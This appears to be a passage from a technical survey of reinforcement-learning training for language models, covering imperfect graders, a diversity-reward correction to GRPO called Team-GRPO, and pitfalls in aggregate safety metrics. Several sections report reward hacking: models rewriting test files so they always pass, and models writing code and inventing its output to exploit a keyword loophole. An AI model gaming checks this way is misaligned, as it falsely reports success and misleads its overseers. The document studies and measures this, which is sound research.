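A KL penalty pulls training back towards the neutral case. When each wrong string belonged to one prompt, a penalty with $\beta = 0.3$ removed the suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the original model's mix of right and wrong answers, so it helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

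### Where the model already makes the mistake

In the main experiment, supervised training taught each wrong string mostly on the prompts where the grader accepted it, so the model was more likely to give a wrong string on those prompts. When the grader accepted a string on only one prompt, the model gave that string about 3.3% of the time on that prompt and 0.5% of the time on each of the others. That one prompt accounted for about 9% of the string's total probability across all prompts, far more than its 1/64 share of the prompts.

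To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained base models to give one wrong string about equally often on every prompt, then changed only which prompts accepted it. If any prompt rejected the string, the shared model suppressed it more than the per-prompt tables did. The difference in the wrong share was 0.049 when one prompt accepted the string and 0.069 when 32 did. Suppression stopped only when all 64 prompts accepted it, and in that case the wrong share rose by 0.439 at the next higher learning rate.

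The threshold explains this pattern. When a mistake is spread evenly, the weighted share is close to the plain share of prompts where the grader accepts it, and the pass rate eventually exceeds any share below 100%. When the model makes the mistake mainly where the grader accepts it, training discourages it on few prompts, and the share of wrong answers rises gradually as the grader accepts it on more prompts. To forecast what training will do, one therefore needs to know both on how many prompts the grader accepts an answer and how often the model gives that answer on prompts where the grader rejects it.

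### Two repairs of equal size

A developer with limited time must choose which of a grader's errors to fix. In a further experiment, the grader accepted two wrong strings on every prompt, one shared by all 64 prompts and one unique to each. One repair removed the shared string, and the other removed all the unique ones. Each repair eliminated exactly 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer, so counting the grader's errors would not distinguish the two repairs.

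| Learning rate | Advantage in accuracy from removing the common string | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (chosen) | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| 0.003 | 38 points | 22 to 55 |

At the higher learning rate, removing the common string gave better accuracy in nine of ten runs. The grader's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

Part of this gap comes from how often the base model gave each kind of wrong answer, which must explain the 6-point gap in the per-prompt tables. If the two effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate and about 2 of the 8 points at the lower one, where the interval for sharing's contribution runs from −3 to 7. The headline figure is real, but it comes from a setting in which training had already begun to amplify the common mistake.

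### Evidence from larger models

The formula for the change in log-probability holds for a network of any size, as long as the steps are small. But a tiny transformer cannot show how large the kernel entries between prompts are in a real language model, or which mistakes count as the same there. With two-digit answers, a shared mistake has to be an identical string. In a large model, different prompts are more likely to share a way of going wrong, such as a shortcut that produces different text each time.

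Measurements by Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest that prompts influence one another strongly in larger models. In three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output when a batch contained at least 64 prompts. The researchers also studied training that rewards the most common answer in a group, which is sometimes wrong. Of 76 prompts where it was wrong, the combined update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82%, because the other prompts outweighed the wrong label.

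Wilson and colleagues also tested errors that follow a common rule instead of sharing the same string. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update for a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its direction. When they reversed the same proportion by penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the update's cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29. At 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the correct one. This is the best evidence that the small model's result applies more widely, since the tests used real language models and errors with varied wording. But they measured only the direction of single updates and did not follow any error through a full training run.

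In full training runs, too, a grader's error rate is a poor guide to the outcome. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimals, using graders designed to make errors. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors, but training with it ended worse, especially for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

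They also tried graders that accepted any response containing a particular word, a loophole that works on every prompt. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that accuracy ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. A correct solution can begin with "Certainly", but rewarding "python" led the model to write code and invent its output. Li and colleagues' model could not show this difference because in it a wrong answer always replaces the right one.

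Li and colleagues hope to explain a disagreement between two other studies. One of them, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the file that tests the solution. A model could rewrite the test so that it always passed, a trick that works on every prompt. About 1.2% of the demonstrations in earlier supervised training used such tricks. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in 96% of its responses, while Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained on the same demonstrations, hardly ever cheated. So a model may rarely use a trick even if it works on every prompt. This would be consistent with the formula if the Llama model initially gave the trick almost no probability, but nobody has checked whether that is the reason.

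At the other extreme, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks whose published tests accept some wrong programs. These errors are specific to each task. In the main model, the share of rewarded responses that failed a much larger set of extra tests did not change detectably between the first quarter of training (14.5%) and the last (15.2%). The share fell slightly in one of two other models. Zhang audited the failing responses from the main model and confirmed that about 48% contained wrong programs. The extra tests had rejected others for reasons such as invalid inputs or time limits.

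This fits the small model only in part, because the theory predicts that training will suppress an answer that few prompts accept. The wrong programs may have had too little in common for training on other prompts to suppress them. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs on the task with the most persistent errors, and no two were the same. This explanation is an inference, and Li and colleagues call their own account of the two studies a hypothesis.

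Step size also matters in larger models. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, using Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. How long it took for hacks to make up more than half of the responses depended on the learning rate and the order of the prompts, and a higher initial rate of hacking did not always make this happen sooner. They fitted a simulator in which rewarding a hack on one prompt can raise or lower hacking on others. It predicted the typical time for unseen training settings with an error of 11%. The simulator forecast hacking well, but the main comparison was with forecasts from five real runs rather than with a simulator that lacked cross-prompt effects, so it does not show how much those effects contributed.

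Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy with an imperfect grader, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Nobody has measured the weighted share $u_{\text{eff}}$ in a real language model, although doing so requires only the model's gradients and the grader's verdicts. Li and colleagues suggest starting with the responses that Zhang released. A stronger test would be to calculate $u_{\text{eff}}$ for many accepted mistakes before training, predict which of them will spread, and then train the model to check the predictions.

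## When a response's reward depends on the rest of its group

So far, a response's reward has depended only on the prompt and the response itself. Some rewards also depend on its groupmates, the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Developers use such rewards because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat a few answers. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan et al., 2025) lowers the reward of an answer that appears often in its group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies a response's quality score by its average difference in meaning from its groupmates. Other rewards score a group on how well it matches a spread of opinion, or on whether it contains at least one correct answer.

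Gao, Shi and colleagues prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean changes the objective when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. With two responses per prompt, the subtraction can remove a diversity bonus entirely.

### How the group mean changes the objective

Subtracting the mean reward of the other responses in the group as a baseline is normally harmless because, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes, their rewards are independent of the response being judged. But when rewards depend on the whole group, changing one response also changes the other responses' rewards, which changes the baseline.

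Suppose two of three responses give the same answer, with quality 1, and the third gives a different answer, with quality 0.4. Each response's reward is its quality plus its average distance from the other two, where the distance is 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones. The third response gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and the other two get 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 each. If the third response had repeated the common answer, all three would have received 1. Giving a different answer thus adds 0.4 to its own reward and 0.5 to each of the others', a total gain of 1.4 for the group. But the third response still has the lowest reward in the group, so GRPO makes it less likely.

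The general result uses two functions of a response $y$. Its own value, $\text{own}(y)$, is the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality, $\text{ext}(y)$, is the total reward its groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

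and methods differ in the weight $\alpha$. The gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = 1$, because a gain for a groupmate counts as much as a gain for the response itself. Using each response's raw reward gives $\alpha = 0$. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$, because it subtracts the average reward of the $G-1$ groupmates, including whatever the response added to it.

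| Update | $\alpha$ for three responses | Net credit for the different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the group's average reward | 1 | 0.4 + 1.0 = +1.4 |
| Raw rewards | 0 | +0.4 |
| GRPO | −1/2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |

Anschel and colleagues argue that their method is unbiased because the reward does not contain the model's parameters. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the correct gradient credits each response with the rewards of the whole group and GRPO does not.

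A developer may prefer to credit each response only for its own reward rather than maximise the group's average. That preference would justify $\alpha = 0$, but neither aim justifies a negative weight, which favours responses that lower their groupmates' rewards.

### Two responses per prompt

Suppose two responses have qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and differ by a distance $d_{12}$, and the reward is $r_i = q_i(1+\lambda d_{12})$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the diversity bonus. Subtracting the mean of the two rewards gives the first response an advantage of

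$$A_1 = r_1 - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1+\lambda d_{12})$$

and the second the opposite. If both have quality 0.8 and $\lambda = 2$, each earns 2.4 when the answers are completely different and 0.8 when they are identical. The advantages are zero in both cases, so GRPO does not favour two different good answers over the same answer given twice.

If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.7, the better response has an advantage of 0.1 when the answers are identical and 0.3 when they are completely different. The bonus therefore triples the push towards the better answer in pairs that are already diverse, and raising $\lambda$ makes this worse. If the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, only the ranking of the pair matters, so the bonus has no effect.

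### Why larger groups do not remove the bias

If the bonus is simply added to quality, each pair's distance counts in the rewards of both members. A response that is unlike the others therefore raises its groupmates' bonuses by as much in total as it raises its own. The correct gradient counts both gains, for a weight of 2. GRPO counts the first and subtracts $1/(G-1)$ of the second, so it keeps only this share of the correct weight:

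$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{G-1}}{2} = \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

The share is zero for a group of two responses, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight and 15/31 for the 32 that Anschel and colleagues used. It never reaches one half. In a very large group, one response barely changes the baseline, so GRPO's update approaches the update for raw rewards, which still omits a response's benefit to the other responses in the group.

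This also affects rewards for matching opinion. Suppose 45% of a survey's respondents choose option A, 30% B, 15% C and 10% D. Gao and colleagues consider a reward equal to twice the target share of the chosen option, minus the share of groupmates that chose the same one. The group's average reward is highest when the model reproduces the survey exactly, but training settles elsewhere:

| Update | A | B | C | D |
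|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two responses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, four responses | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, eight responses | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw rewards | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Correct gradient | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

When two responses choose the same option, both lose reward. Training on raw rewards penalizes each response only for its own loss, and GRPO also counts the other response's loss in its favor, so both methods make popular options too common.

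For some rewards, GRPO does worse in larger groups. One such reward multiplies a response's correctness by the number of different strategies in its group. According to exact calculations by Gao and colleagues, GRPO reaches 67% of the best method's score with groups of two responses, 53% with four and 44% with eight. It falls short because it settles on a single correct strategy.

A developer can sometimes compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight, but no factor works for groups of two. If the reward multiplies quality by distance, no factor fully corrects it, because the distance between a good response and a poor one adds more to the good one's reward. In calculations with graded qualities and continuous distances, the best factor reached 11% of the optimum with two responses, 89% with four and 96% with eight, so retuning the bonus is reasonable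 for groups of eight but not for pairs.

### Crediting a response's effect on the others

The corrected estimator, Team-GRPO, recalculates the group's average reward as if the response had never been there:

$$A_i = G\left[\bar r(\text{group}) - \bar r(\text{group without } i)\right]$$

In the three-response example, the average reward is 1.467. Without the different answer, the average would be 1, so that answer has an advantage of 3 × (1.467 − 1) = +1.4. Without one of the common answers, the remaining two responses would earn 2 and 1.4, an average of 1.7, so each common answer has an advantage of 3 × (1.467 − 1.7) = −0.7. The comparison group's average is a valid baseline because the group excludes the response being scored.

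With only two responses, removing one leaves the other with nothing to differ from, so Team-GRPO adds the two rewards and subtracts an estimate of that total based on the other response and the rest of the batch. The method needs no further model calls for rewards based on pairwise distances, but it needs one extra call per response if a judge scores the group as a whole. Its updates are also noisier. For groups of four or more, their variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of ordinary training with a leave-one-out baseline.

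The same idea applies to a reward for at least one success. If every response gets a reward of 1 whenever the group contains a correct answer, all the rewards are equal and GRPO produces no update. Removing a response changes the result only if it was the sole correct one, so, as Decugis and colleagues point out, only groups with exactly one success produce an update. With eight responses, that is 38% of groups at a pass rate of 10%, but 3% at a pass rate of 50%. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a different baseline to get a signal from more groups. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) samples more responses than the number of tries in the objective, and derives advantages that are unbiased and sum to zero. Gao and colleagues show that this second paper's estimator and the diversity credit in *SetPO* (2026) are both special cases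 of Team-GRPO.

### Matching a spread of opinion

Gao and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options, using an additive diversity bonus. In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the absolute differences between the predicted and final probabilities added up to at most 0.018 over the four options.

They then used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The table gives the squared difference between the model's answer probabilities and the survey's, summed over the options, on 510 questions not used in training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

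| Method | Two responses | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Raw rewards | 0.131 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two responses per question, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but the error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's.

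Other corrections work about as well in larger groups. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every response in a set the same reward and averages over many overlapping sets. In this experiment, its error was 0.078 with four responses and 0.074 with eight. The method needs more responses than a set contains, so it can't use just two.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, reward each response according to how far its answer's frequency among the other responses in the group falls below the target. They also prove that subtracting the group mean adds a bias towards fewer distinct answers, with weight $1/G$. Their reward already counts repeated answers at twice the usual weight, so only this small bias remains. The error in the survey experiment was 0.096 with four responses and 0.073 with eight. In their own tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave heads a probability of 0.678 when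 told to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target.

### Open-ended answers

For a test of diversity, Gao and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 4,000 requests, with quality and distance combined as in the two-response example. NoveltyBench then drew ten answers to each of 400 open-ended prompts. It counts the answers that are meaningfully different and calculates a "utility" score by adding up the quality of new answers, with less weight on later ones. The results are averages over three runs:

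| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, two responses | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, two responses | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight responses | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight responses | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO had the best first answers, so a test that samples only one answer per prompt would have missed the loss of diversity. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on pairs gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the one trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. Strengthening the bonus did not help GRPO with pairs, as the formula predicts. The number of different answers fell from 3.19 with $\lambda = 1$ to 2.65 with $\lambda = 2$.

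GRPO had also moved further from the original model, which could have reduced diversity on its own. At equal distance from that model, Team-GRPO trained on pairs still produced 1.12 more distinct answers and scored 0.84 points higher on utility. A separate language-model judge ranked the methods in the same order at both group sizes. But all runs used one model and at most 150 training steps, so the size of the advantage may differ with other models or longer training.

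The earlier results for DARLING show that GRPO does not always cancel a diversity reward. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using centred rewards and groups of eight. It gave 5.49 different answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after training on quality alone. Their reward multiplies quality by diversity, with no separate quality term, so diversity counts for more than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This may explain why enough of the diversity signal remained, but the two studies also used different models and distance measures.

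### Spite and altruism

Gao and colleagues compare GRPO with spite in small populations. Schaffer (1988) showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that stable behaviour in a finite population raises an individual's own payoff and lowers its competitors' payoffs, more so in smaller populations. GRPO's negative weight on the other responses' rewards is likewise largest in small groups.

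The same number appears in biology, where an individual's relatedness to the others in a population of $N$ is $-1/(N-1)$ when measured against the whole population, including itself. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that indiscriminate harm in such a population is selfish rather than spiteful, because the individual benefits from weaker competition. "Selfish" would fit GRPO better too, since lowering a groupmate's reward lowers the group mean and so raises a response's own advantage.

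The different answer in the three-response example also resembles an altruistic gene, though this comparison is an inference and does not come from Gao and colleagues. In *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, Wade (1985) describes a gene as altruistic if its covariance with fitness is negative within groups and positive between them. The different answer's covariance with reward has the same signs. If the model gives that answer 5% of the time, the covariance is −0.005 within groups and +0.019 between groups sampled for the same prompt.

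Under the idealised update used earlier with the Price equation, GRPO follows the covariance within groups, while the gradient of the group's average reward follows the covariance between groups. Updating on raw rewards follows the sum of the two, which is +0.014 here. With ordinary rewards, which don't depend on the rest of the group, all three have the same sign. The covariance between groups for one prompt carries information because the policy determines which responses those groups contain, whereas the covariance between prompts only adds noise to the update.

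GRPO discards that information because the advantages in every group sum to zero, whatever the group's average reward. This resembles the soft selection described earlier, which Wade explains cannot produce selection between groups. A developer can restore such selection by comparing several groups for the same prompt. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in molecular design, and gives more of a diverse group's credit to the members that contributed most to its diversity. Arabi and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which they split 256 responses into four subgroups and gave each response its subgroup's score minus the average of the four, but training did not reduce the error.

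The comparison with altruism fails in three ways. Altruists in nature often benefit relatives that live nearby, whereas GRPO draws the members of a group independently and forms new groups at every step. A developer can also change how training credits a response's effect on its groupmates, as Team-GRPO does, and natural selection has no equivalent. Most importantly, the different answer helps its group only while it is rare. A group of only altruists does well, but if all three responses gave the different answer, each would earn 0.4 instead of the 1 that each earns when all three give the common answer.

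## How aggregate safety figures mislead and how to audit them

Developers often summarise a model's safety as an average, such as the share of its test responses that a grader judges safe. A fall in that share after training means that training made the model less safe only if the prompts, their weights and the rule for which responses count all stayed the same.

### What a fixed set of prompts rules out

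Let $m(x)$ be the share of safe responses to prompt $x$ and $w(x)$ the weight of that prompt in the headline figure $M$. If the weights stay fixed, the change in the headline figure is

$$\Delta M = \sum_x w(x)\,\Delta m(x)$$

Because the weights are never negative, the headline figure $M$ can fall on a fixed set of prompts only if the safe rate fell on at least one of them.

The conflict between succeeding in one try and succeeding in several is no exception, since mean accuracy fell there only because pass rates dropped on some prompts.

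The mean can rise even when some prompts get worse. If 90 prompts go from 90% safe to 95% and the other ten fall from 90% to 60%, the mean rises from 90% to 91.5%.

### A changed mix of prompts

Suppose training raises the safe rate from 95% to 97% on easy prompts and from 60% to 65% on hard ones. Meanwhile, the developer updates the test set, raising the share of hard prompts from 20% to 50%. The overall safe rate falls from 88% to 81%.

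| | Old mix (80% easy, 20% hard) | New mix (50% easy, 50% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| New model | 90.6% | 81.0% |

The headline figure compares the old model on the old mix with the new model on the new mix. The new model is safer on both mixes, by 2.6 points on the old one and 3.5 on the new one. The old model scores 10.5 points lower on the new, harder mix than on the old one. This drop is the between-prompt term of the two-level Price equation, and adding the 3.5-point improvement on the new mix gives the total change of −7. The same total can also be split into a gain of 2.6 points from the model and a loss of 9.6 from the mix. The two splits differ because the model improved more on hard prompts.

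The reverse case is more worrying. A model that fell from 97% to 95% on easy prompts and from 65% to 60% on hard ones would appear to improve from 81% to 88% overall if the test changed from an even mix to 80% easy prompts.

Test sets change between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, says that earlier tests had become relatively saturated, so OpenAI replaced them with difficult conversations based on cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. The card warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company updated the tracking and surveillance part of its multi-turn tests.

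The remedy is to run the older model on the new tests too. OpenAI lists earlier models beside the new one. When it revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised versions.

Running both models on the new prompts does not remove a bias in how the developer chose those prompts. Suppose two models each respond unsafely to 10% of all prompts, and their failures are independent. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%, although they are equally safe overall. This example is hypothetical, but attacker models wrote the prompts for one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests to defeat past models, and OpenAI gives this as the reason for the earlier models' lower refusal rates. A second test uses attackers that adapt to whichever model they face, which makes it a fairer comparison.

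### Ratios with a moving denominator

Even with a fixed set of prompts, a pooled ratio can change when the corresponding ratio stays the same on every prompt. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of the responses to one prompt and 80% of the responses to another. Half of the accepted responses to the first prompt are wrong, compared with 10% for the second. The pooled share of accepted responses that are wrong is

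$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1}{0.2 + 0.8} = 18\%$$

Training then raises both acceptance rates to 100% without changing the proportion of wrong answers among the accepted responses to either prompt. The pooled share of wrong answers becomes $(0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 30\%$ because the first prompt now supplies half of the accepted responses, up from a fifth.

Li and colleagues, who studied wrong answers that a grader accepts on many prompts, derive the size of this drift. If $a(x)$ is the original acceptance rate and $\rho(x)$ the wrong share on each prompt, the total change as all acceptance rates approach 100% is

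$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_x(a,\rho)}{\mathbb{E}_x[a]}$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.06 and the mean acceptance rate is 0.5, so the pooled share rises by 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. It rises whenever prompts with low acceptance rates have higher wrong shares, which seems likely for hard problems.

In their multiplication experiment, the pooled wrong share drifts by +0.057 under the neutral form of training, even though this form by construction leaves the wrong share unchanged on every prompt. The drift is twice the average per-prompt change of +0.028 they measured at the chosen learning rate when all prompts accepted the same wrong string. Because of this drift, they average the wrong share over prompts instead of pooling it.

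The pooled share still accurately describes the accepted responses. In the two-prompt example, wrong responses that pass the grader rise from 9% to 30% of all responses, which matters to anyone who relies on the grader. But the rise is not evidence that the model has come to prefer wrong answers to right ones.

A safety ratio can drift in the same way if its denominator depends on the model's behaviour. For example, if training makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, the share of its refusals that were unnecessary falls, even if it refuses just as many harmless requests as before.

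Evaluators must also decide what counts as a model's own answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, so its scores blended the two models' results. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

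Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. If it had solved 80% of the rest, it would have scored 80% on the tasks it handled alone and 52% with refusals counted as failures. The evaluators also compared it with other models on the tasks it had handled alone. Using the same tasks for every model keeps the denominator fixed, but the refusals still determine which tasks are compared.

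### Gains that hide losses

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested whether training a model to be fair about gender affects its fairness in other respects. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. Two of each question's three options name a person or group, and the third is a neutral answer such as "Not answerable".

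Half of the questions have an ambiguous context. For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say who is the good teacher. Nothing in the text settles the question, so the neutral answer is correct. In the other half, the context includes facts that identify the right person.

They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,847 of the gender questions. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling groups of responses. They then tested the models on all nine attributes. Pooled over both contexts, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but for physical appearance the two contexts moved in opposite directions:

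| Model | All questions | Ambiguous context | Clear context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

After training, the models more often picked a person when the text gave no grounds for choosing one. Llama also got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points).

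The losses appear only when the results are split by both context and attribute. Averaged over all attributes, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 to 4 points in each model.

Accuracy fell in one context and rose by more in the other, and the two contexts have equal numbers of questions, so the pooled figure rose. Paraschou and colleagues call this pattern Simpson's paradox, but a true reversal would need accuracy to fall in both contexts while the pooled figure rose. By the fixed-weight result, that can happen only if the weights change.

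For Mistral, the denominator also changed. The model failed to give a valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before training, and to one afterwards. The published accuracies match a calculation that excludes invalid answers. If invalid answers count as wrong, the drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions shrinks from 11.0 to 7.6 points, and the pooled gain grows from 6.5 to 11.0 points. Neither rule is obviously better, because a model that gives no valid answer to an ambiguous question has not picked anyone.

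The fixed-weight formula also points to a probable misprint. For questions about transgender people, Qwen's accuracy before training is listed as 83.3% in ambiguous contexts, 70.4% in clear ones and 83.3% overall. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the ambiguous figure should be about 96.3%. Qwen's gain on those ambiguous questions would then be 0.7 points instead of 13.7, and its average gain on all ambiguous questions would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.9.

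The drops for physical appearance are large in two of the models and statistically significant in all three. Their cause is less clear. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned something about the format as well as about fairness, because training and testing used the same benchmark and similar formats. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong guesses followed stereotypes.

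### What developers report

System cards from 2026 largely separate results by type of test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives safe-response rates by category, with further tables for users under 18, tasks in which the model takes actions, and requests that include images. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 distinguishes harmful single requests, unnecessary refusals of benign requests, and longer conversations. These distinctions matter because a model can become safer on harmful requests just by refusing more of everything, and a single combined score could hide the rise in unnecessary refusals.

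The summaries are more general than the tables. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra performed on par with or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. Its section on images reports a lower score on hate. The difference was not statistically significant, which is consistent with "on par" but does not rule out a real decline. Anthropic, by contrast, describes Claude Mythos 5.1's safety results as mixed compared with those of Claude Mythos 5.

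Figures can also lose their qualifications when they are repeated in another document. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The system card follows this figure by referring readers to the limits of the evaluations, including that models may recognise a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page for the public, gives the figure without that reference. The total could also have fallen by half even if flags increased on some kinds of task.

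### Freezing and reweighting the prompts

An audit that avoids these problems starts with a fixed set of prompts that the developer keeps out of training. The auditor decides in advance how to count refusals and invalid answers, then runs the old and new models on them with the same grader, instructions and sampling settings. The steps of this audit are inferences from the algebra and experiments in the earlier sections, except for the measurements credited to papers.

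A frozen set must eventually change, because models come to do well on all of it or its prompts leak into training data. When it changes, the best solution is to run both models on both versions. If the old model is no longer available, the auditor can weight the new model's category results by the old shares, the same adjustment that made the Berkeley admission rates comparable. In the example this gives $0.8 \times 97 + 0.2 \times 65 = 90.6\%$, which is comparable with the old 88%.

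Reweighting assumes that the prompts in each category are as hard as before. If the new "hard" prompts are harder than the old ones, the adjusted figure will still understate the improvement. Keeping some old prompts in each new version provides a check, because any change in scores on those prompts must come from the model or from sampling noise.

### Reporting the two covariances

A frozen test shows how far a trait has changed, but not whether the reward is still pushing it up or down. An auditor can check this using the training records, which already contain several responses to each prompt with their rewards. The auditor scores those responses for the trait and separately reports the within-prompt and between-prompt covariances of reward and trait.

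Chance variation in small groups slightly biases both figures. To correct for this with groups of $G$ responses, the auditor multiplies the within-prompt figure by $G/(G-1)$, then subtracts $1/G$ of that corrected figure from the between-prompt figure. In the hedging example, this recovers the true values of +0.016 within prompts and −0.081 between prompts.

If the trait in that example were agreement with users' false beliefs instead of hedging, a developer who saw only the pooled covariance of −0.065 might conclude that the reward discouraged agreement, even though training was making it more common. For standard GRPO, the auditor should also report the average product of advantage and trait, because dividing by each group's standard deviation can change the sign of the average.

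### How many responses each prompt needs

One response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the overall safe rate. Estimating the within-prompt covariance requires at least two responses per prompt, and identifying which prompts are unsafe requires far more.

Chakma and colleagues measured this for the similar task of listing the mathematics problems that a model solves at most 10% of the time. They estimated how well two such lists would agree if they evaluated the same model twice. Agreement is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

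| Responses per problem | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (extrapolated) | 0.90 |

To test the method, the researchers fixed predictions for 40 and 64 responses before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. The numbers apply to one small model and 1,023 problems. They depend on how many prompts lie close to the threshold, so an auditor would have to repeat the calculation for a safety test.

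A single large sample also gives more consistent lists than several small ones. With 128 responses per problem in one pass, two lists had an agreement of 0.88. When Chakma and colleagues split the same number of responses into four blocks of 32 and listed a problem only if it fell below the threshold in all four, agreement dropped to 0.79.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If all eight responses to a prompt are safe, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. If all of 128 responses are safe, the upper limit is 2.3%.

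### The distribution of changes

An auditor can plot the change in the safe rate on each prompt to reveal losses like those on the ambiguous questions in BBQ. But sampling noise makes the plot look worse than it should. Suppose a prompt's safe rate is exactly 80% under both models, and the auditor samples 16 responses from each. The measured change has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and about 6% of such prompts will appear to get worse by 25 percentage points or more.

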